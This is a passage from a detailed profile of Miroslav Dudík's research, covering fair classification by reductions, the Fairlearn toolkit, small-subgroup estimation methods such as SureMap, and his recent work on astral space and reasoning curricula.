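Much of this mathematics is close to Dudík's earlier work. Maxent constrains the averages of features such as rainfall, and the fairness method constrains average predictions within groups. Both loosen their constraints because sample averages are inexact, and the amount of loosening needed usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Both also use an exponential formula, which gives a probability for each map cell in Maxent and a penalty for each constraint in the fairness method. The algorithm Dudík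 and Gordon applied to poker also raised penalties round by round, and his adviser Schapire had helped develop the game method.

But the 2018 paper does not cite the maximum-entropy work, and Langford and Beygelzimer also had long experience with reductions. The resemblance helps explain why Dudík was well prepared for the problem, but isn't evidence of why he chose it.

### Tests on four datasets

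Agarwal and colleagues tested the method with logistic regression and boosted decision trees, training on three-quarters of each dataset and testing on the rest. They predicted whether 48,842 adults earned more than $50,000 a year and whether 60,420 people in a Dutch census had prestigious occupations, with gender as the protected attribute. They also predicted reoffending among 7,918 defendants and bar-exam results for 20,649 law students, with race as the protected attribute. Another version of the income task used four groups, defined by gender and by whether a person was white.

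Dudík and his co-authors compared the reduction with the 2016 method of Hardt, Price and Srebro. For demographic parity, they also compared it with two methods by Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders. One reweights the training examples once, and the other changes the labels of borderline cases.

The reduction matched or beat the alternatives, within statistical uncertainty. One-time reweighting gave a good trade-off between accuracy and fairness but often left a substantial disparity, and relabelling often gave a worse trade-off than necessary. The 2016 method removed nearly all of the disparity but sometimes made more errors than the reduction at a similar level of fairness. Almost all the methods reduced disparity considerably with little loss of accuracy, so the reduction's main advantage was that it lets a user choose any point on the trade-off and any definition of fairness that fits the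 linear form.

To compare all the methods on an equal footing, Agarwal and colleagues included the protected attribute among the features at both training and test time. The results therefore do not show how well the reduction works without that attribute at decision time, although the ability to work without it is one of the method's main selling points.

The tests also treated the recorded labels as correct. If past interviewers rejected qualified women, a classifier can satisfy equalized odds on their records and still repeat their mistakes. *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (2023) examined this problem by corrupting labels and removing examples from the training data. Fairness was more stable with the exponentiated-gradient method than with simple reweighting, but artificial corruption may not resemble the prejudice in real records. In their blog post, Dudík and his co-authors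 wrote that it might be necessary to collect more data, monitor the effects of decisions over time, or avoid machine learning altogether in some areas.

### From decisions to scores

Many organizations want a score to help a person make a decision, such as a predicted first-year grade or a risk of default. A classifier that is fair at one cutoff may be unfair at another. *Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) extended the method to such scores. Zhiwei Steven Wu was at the University of Minnesota, and Agarwal had moved to Microsoft's laboratory in Redmond.

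Their first definition extends demographic parity to every cutoff z, requiring the same share of people in each group to score at least z. This creates infinitely many constraints, so they used a grid of 40 cutoffs in their experiments. Deciding whether a person's score should be at least z is a yes-or-no classification problem, where the penalty for each answer is the change in prediction error from moving the score past z. The 2018 algorithm can solve this problem, but each person appears 40 times in the training data. To save time, the researchers devised two shortcuts that keep the dataset at its original size and use ordinary regression, though neither is guaranteed to find the best answer.

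The second definition, bounded group loss, requires that the average prediction error in each group stay below a chosen level. It does not force a system to serve one group worse just to match another. It needs no grid of cutoffs, because a penalty on a group's error gives that group's examples more weight. With 900 people in one group and 100 in another, a penalty of 0.1 on the smaller group's average error doubles the weight of each of its members. If no available model can meet the limit, the algorithm reports this, and that group may need more data or better features.

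The experiments covered only the first definition. On predictions of law students' grades and of crime rates in US communities, the new method outperformed a linear method that removes correlation with the protected attribute. But on the income data, the 2018 method did slightly better, even though it enforces demographic parity at only one cutoff and the researchers measured the worst violation across all cutoffs. They attributed this difference, which was statistically significant on the full dataset but not on a sample of 2,000 people, to their shortcuts. They advised users to treat a steep trade-off between accuracy and fairness as a possible sign of poor data, and warned that the best intervention is sometimes not technological.

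### Random decisions and later comparisons

The 2018 method can give different decisions to two people with identical records, because it may draw a different classifier at random for each. The rates are fair on average, but that may not satisfy a person who received the worse decision.

Agarwal and colleagues also offered a grid search, which tries a range of weights on the fairness constraints, trains one classifier for each and lets the user choose one. Its results on test data were very close to those of the randomized version. With two groups, demographic parity requires a search over one number. With four groups, it requires a search over three, and equalized odds requires six, which they considered too much computation.

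A single classifier also needs less storage. The randomized version has to keep every classifier it might draw, which *FIFA* (2022) describes as less feasible for very large models. But the grid search can be less effective. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested both methods on synthetic data with differential privacy, a guarantee that limits what the data can reveal about any one person. The randomized method improved fairness modestly and inconsistently while largely preserving accuracy, and the grid search barely improved fairness. Alabi (2019), in *The Cost of a Reductions Approach to Private Fair Optimization*, had instead built privacy into the learning process.

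Randomization also makes the method less useful for ranking people. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared it with FairTFM, a newer method, on income data from Alabama. With age as the protected attribute, the older method had the better trade-off between accuracy and equalized odds. When the comparison used AUC, which measures ranking, the older method's performance dropped sharply and FairTFM did best overall. One likely reason is that averaging the yes-or-no answers of five equally weighted classifiers gives only six possible scores, so many people tie, as map cells did in GARP's forecasts.

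The choice of fairness definition also affects the results. In a test reported in *Measuring Fairness in Financial Transaction Machine Learning Models* (2025), a demographic parity constraint reduced the total number of fairness failures but increased failures on the true positive rate, the share of actual positives that a model finds. Demographic parity does not constrain that rate, so equalized odds or a similar definition is a better fit for users who care about it. The original method also handles only two labels. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends it to several classes.

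These comparisons use different data and measures, so they do not produce a single ranking of methods. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) found in *BiMi Sheets* that researchers often compare new methods with a small set of established ones, mostly from 2016 to 2019, and overlook more recent work. The 2018 method's frequent appearance in such tests is therefore weak evidence that it is still among the best. Dudík also co-wrote *FairnessEval* (Baraldi, Brucato and colleagues, 2025), which presents a framework for comparing fairness methods under common conditions.

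## Fairlearn and his work since 2019: from correcting models to measuring harm

Dudík started Fairlearn in May 2018 as a Python package for the reduction algorithm in that year's fairness paper. The package corrected only yes-or-no classifiers. He and Hanna Wallach then tried to bring the research to companies that build machine-learning products. According to Fairlearn's *About Us* page, they found that practitioners seldom needed to correct such a classifier. Many were predicting quantities or ranking items instead, and most had more basic problems to solve first. Practitioners commonly needed a way to find out which people a system was harming.

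### What product teams needed

The most detailed evidence on these needs comes from a study that Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University began as a summer intern at Microsoft Research. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan, Hal Daumé III, Dudík and Wallach interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at 10 major companies for *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018). They presented the work in May 2019 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction.

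They began with short interviews of six product managers, then interviewed 29 people in a wider range of jobs for 40 to 60 minutes each. They asked these 29 to recall a time when their team had found a fairness problem, and to imagine going back with an oracle that could answer any question, so that they would not limit themselves to tools they thought possible. They then surveyed 267 practitioners anonymously to check how common the interviewees' difficulties were.

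Most researchers had treated the training data as fixed and tried to correct the model, but most of the interviewees' teams looked to the data first. About a fifth of survey respondents said their team had tried to fix a fairness problem. Of those, 73% said their team had collected more data, the most common remedy. One engineer working on automated essay scoring needed high-scoring essays by African American students, but the team's data contained very few. A reduction can give those few essays more weight but can't add new ones.

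Many teams also had no systematic way to find fairness problems. They learned of problems from customers or the press, or, as one engineer put it, when "someone raises hell online". Of the respondents who answered the relevant question, 49% said their team had found possible fairness problems. Among the others, 80% suspected that some had gone undetected. Only 21% of respondents said their team gave fairness at least a lot of priority, while 36% said it gave none.

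Some remedies left the model unchanged. One team's image captioner kept labelling female doctors as nurses, so the team replaced both labels with "healthcare professional".

Holstein and his co-authors recruited through personal contacts and deliberately approached teams whose products had already attracted bad press. Many people declined, often because they feared leaks. The percentages are therefore not estimates for the whole industry, and the interviewees were probably more committed to fairness than most of their colleagues. The obstacles they described are more telling because even motivated people ran into them. The study did not count how often teams needed to correct a binary classifier, so that claim rests on the project's own account.

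### From a package to a community project

Staff from Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's cloud service for building models, joined Fairlearn in the second half of 2019, and regular releases began. Assessment became a central part of the library. Its main assessment tool, MetricFrame, performs disaggregated evaluation, which means calculating any chosen measure, such as the error rate, separately for every group. It takes as input the true outcomes, the model's predictions and each person's group.

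The library still includes the reduction algorithm. It also includes techniques that alter the data before training and the 2016 method of Hardt, Price and Srebro, which was the main alternative to the reduction in the 2018 tests.

In 2021 Fairlearn moved from Microsoft's control to independent governance. Like the later versions of Maxent, it uses the MIT licence. Its six maintainers in 2023 included Hilde Weerts of Eindhoven University of Technology and three Microsoft employees, one of whom was Dudík. The project now lists nine maintainers, still including Dudík.

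### Two kinds of harm

In a short paper, *Fairlearn* (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023), the maintainers describe fairness as a "sociotechnical challenge", meaning that it depends on the people and institutions around a system as well as on its code. Because unfairness has many sources, some of them social, nobody can fully "de-bias" a system or guarantee that it is fair. Practitioners can assess who may be harmed, compare the effects of possible remedies and decide which trade-offs to accept. Sometimes they should argue against deploying the system at all.

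This is more a change of emphasis than a reversal. Dudík and his co-authors had given a similar warning in their 2018 blog post, though their main contribution then was an algorithm.

Fairlearn focuses on two types of harm. Allocation harms occur when a system distributes opportunities or resources in a way that can seriously damage people's lives. For example, a system that recommends patients for extra care may choose Black patients less often than white patients who are equally ill. Quality-of-service harms occur when a product works less well for some people, as when an image-recognition system makes more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Dudík and Wallach explained both types in a webinar for Microsoft.

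These categories leave out some of the problems that product teams described to Holstein. An image search for "CEO" that returns mostly white men reinforces a stereotype, though it may not deny anyone a job or return poor results for any group of users. One search team experimented with changing such results and found that many users considered the change a form of manipulation, a dispute that measuring each group's error rate would not settle.

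### Criticism of fairness toolkits

Holstein and colleagues wrote that early fairness tools often seemed to be designed around the available algorithms more than users' needs. That describes Fairlearn in 2018 fairly well, and the project's turn to assessment was partly a response to this.

Another criticism is that toolkits encourage people to treat fairness as a property of a model, separate from the setting in which it will be used. Weerts and colleagues reply that the project puts its teaching material in the software's documentation, so that users learn about the social questions alongside the code. They try to base each worked example on a realistic use and on harm to real people. The user guide also discusses fairness problems in several popular benchmark datasets.

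The criticism of legal language applies more directly to Dudík's earlier work. Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. Regulators use the four-fifths rule, which the 2018 paper had invoked, as a rule of thumb for finding such cases. In *The Four-Fifths Rule Is Not Disparate Impact* (2022), Elizabeth Anne Watkins, Michael McKenna and Jiahao Chen accused fairness researchers of entering a field they did not understand. Weerts and colleagues cite this critique when explaining that Fairlearn's documentation avoids legal terms because AI fairness is related to anti-discrimination law but distinct from it.

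These replies are sensible, but they depend on users reading the documentation. The library still lets anyone calculate a demographic parity difference with a single function, and the 2023 paper offers no evidence that the teaching material changes what users do. MetricFrame also requires data on each person's group. Many of the teams in Holstein's study did not have that data, and 70% of the respondents who answered a question about this said tools that work without it would be very useful.

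### Too few people in each group

Even a team with complete records faces a statistical problem when it looks at several attributes together, because some groups become very small. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a sample of 5,000 hospital patients with diabetes. Of the 2,689 women in the sample, 620 are over 80, and only six of those are Hispanic. Dividing the patients by race, age and gender gives 32 groups, nearly half with fewer than 25 members.

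If a system makes mistakes on 20% of patients in every group, the observed error rate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points in a group of 620 patients and 16 points in a group of six. In the group of six, there is also about a one-in-four chance of seeing no mistakes. Analysts often drop such small groups or merge them into a category like "other", which can hide the people most at risk.

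Christine Herlihy and Kimberly Truong, then at the University of Maryland and Oregon State University, worked on a remedy with Dudík and Alexandra Chouldechova of Microsoft Research. Their method, structured regression, uses the whole sample to estimate the rate in each group. The estimate m_a for group a starts from an overall level and adds an effect for each attribute, plus an adjustment for the exact combination. It can also use other facts about the group, such as its average number of earlier hospital visits. The method picks the weights w_j on all these features to minimize

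Σ (m_a − y_a)² / s_a² + β Σ |w_j|,

where y_a is the rate observed in group a and s_a² is the estimated variance of that rate, which is larger for small groups. The second term is the same kind of penalty as in Maxent. If β is zero, the method returns the observed rates, and if it is very large, every group gets the same average. The researchers choose a value in between by testing how well the estimates predict data held out from the fit.

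Most of the information about Hispanic women over 80 comes from other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80, because six patients are seldom enough to justify a large adjustment of their own. Dudík's earlier work with David Blei on species with few sightings relied on a similar idea.

To test the method, the researchers treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the full population, drew 20 samples of 5,000 and estimated six measures of a model's performance. Structured regression was much more accurate than separate estimates for each group, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Two older statistical methods were similarly accurate, so the main advantages of structured regression are its confidence intervals and its ability to use extra information about each group.

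The method can also help to show why performance differs. Herlihy and her co-authors reanalysed how well five companies' speech-recognition systems had transcribed 4,282 recordings of 105 speakers. Error rates were highest for Black men, followed by Black women, white men and white women. When the researchers treated every recording as independent, the combination of race and gender seemed to matter beyond the separate effects of each. But recordings of the same person tend to have similar error rates. When the researchers averaged the results for each speaker, they still found effects of race and gender but no clear evidence of an additional effect from the combination. They cautioned that such an effect might exist but be too small to detect in these data.

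### SureMap

Mikhail Khodak had pointed out to Herlihy's team that their problem resembled one from classical statistics. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein showed that pulling estimates of several averages towards a common value can reduce their total squared error. Khodak, Mackey, Chouldechova and Dudík built on this idea in *SureMap* (2024).

As a simplified example, suppose that a system's average error rate is 20%, and that the groups' true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points around that average. In a group of six, the system makes three mistakes, so the observed rate is 50%. The best estimate gives the group's own data a weight of about 9%, so the estimated rate is 23%. If the observed rate were also 50% in a group of 620, that group's data would get a weight of 91% and the estimate would be 47%.

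SureMap learns from the data how much rates vary with each attribute and each combination of attributes, which takes eight numbers for race, sex and age. It therefore moves a small group's estimate towards the rate expected from that group's attributes, rather than towards one average for all groups. It sets these numbers using a formula of Stein's that estimates the error of an estimate without using the true rates, so it doesn't have to hold back scarce data.

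The method can also combine evidence from several organizations. If many hospitals buy the same model, each can share the average result and the number of patients in each group without sharing individual records. Khodak and colleagues tested this with a model trained on Californian census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, and estimated its error rates in the other 49 states and Puerto Rico. With a tenth of the data, SureMap typically halved the error of the separate group estimates, and it improved on them in 48 of the 50 places. On a set of speech-recognition tasks, it cut the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Adding data from even one other organization improved the estimates.

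For a single organization, the results were more mixed. SureMap clearly beat the alternatives, including structured regression, on the diabetes data and on income predictions by a language model. On speech data, it performed about as well as a James-Stein method. The researchers could not establish a reliable true rate for groups with fewer than 40 records in the full dataset, so they left these groups out of the tests, and the method's accuracy for them is unknown.

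Khodak and colleagues warn that pulling estimates together makes a system look fairer than the raw figures suggest. If the system in the example really failed half the time for the group of six, an estimate of 23% would hide a serious harm. They advise users to examine confidence intervals as well as the estimates. For a group that small, it is often more useful to collect more data, as many of the product teams in Holstein's study had tried to do.

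### His current post and research

Microsoft listed Dudík as a Senior Principal Researcher Manager in December 2025, and his papers from the summer of 2026 still list his affiliation as Microsoft Research. He appears to have made no public statements on AI safety or governance beyond fairness. His recent research is mostly theoretical, and much of it is with Schapire.

Dudík, Schapire and Matus Telgarsky have written a book on convex functions, the bowl-shaped functions that many learning algorithms minimize. They posted the first draft in 2022 as *Convex Analysis at Infinity*. The final draft, dated December 2025, is titled *Astral Space*, and Princeton University Press scheduled the book for 2026.

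Some convex functions have no lowest point. For example, e^(−x) keeps falling as x grows but never reaches zero. Maxent without its margins can have the same problem. In the earlier example of four cells with rainfall values of 0, 1, 2 and 3, if every sighting comes from the wettest cell, a weight of 5 on rainfall gives that cell a probability of 0.993. A larger weight always fits the sightings better, so no finite weight is best. Such cases make it harder to prove that an algorithm converges, according to the abstract of the ICML 2024 tutorial *Convex Analysis at Infinity*.

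The book adds points at infinity to ordinary space so that these functions can reach their minimum there. One point for each direction is not enough, because two travellers who head east forever on parallel roads a mile apart go in the same direction, but one always stays a mile north of the other. Astral space therefore gives them different points at infinity. Astral space is the smallest extension of this kind in which every linear function, such as the distance north, still varies continuously.

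Dudík's two papers of 2026 deal with language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Training such models often requires expensive worked solutions from people or a stronger model. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyse a learner that first attempts each problem, checks its final answer and requests worked solutions only for the kinds of problem it gets wrong. The approach comes from boosting, a technique Schapire helped invent, in which each new model concentrates on the errors of the previous ones.

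Reducing the error rate from 1% to 0.1% takes about ten times as many worked solutions with ordinary training, but with the new method the leading term in the bound on that number grows by only half. The learner still needs about ten times as many problems with checkable answers, so the method helps most where answers are easy to check but worked solutions are hard to produce, as in much of mathematics and programming. The guarantee assumes that some model of the type being trained could answer every problem correctly.

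In the sequel, *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the learner creates its own shorter problems. It predicts the result of a long calculation, such as a running sum on a clock face, by learning to solve short stretches and then joining them. If a model has a 50% chance of getting ten steps right, its chance of getting a hundred right is about one in a thousand, assuming the stretches are independent. Training directly on the long problem would therefore produce very few successes to learn from. The new method only requires the starting model to succeed fairly often on short stretches.

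When a teacher can reveal the state of the calculation at any step, the number of steps the learner must ask about grows more slowly than any fixed power of the calculation's length. These results apply only to calculations without randomness whose next step depends only on the current state. The theory therefore excludes most language models, which can look back over all the preceding text and choose their words partly at random.
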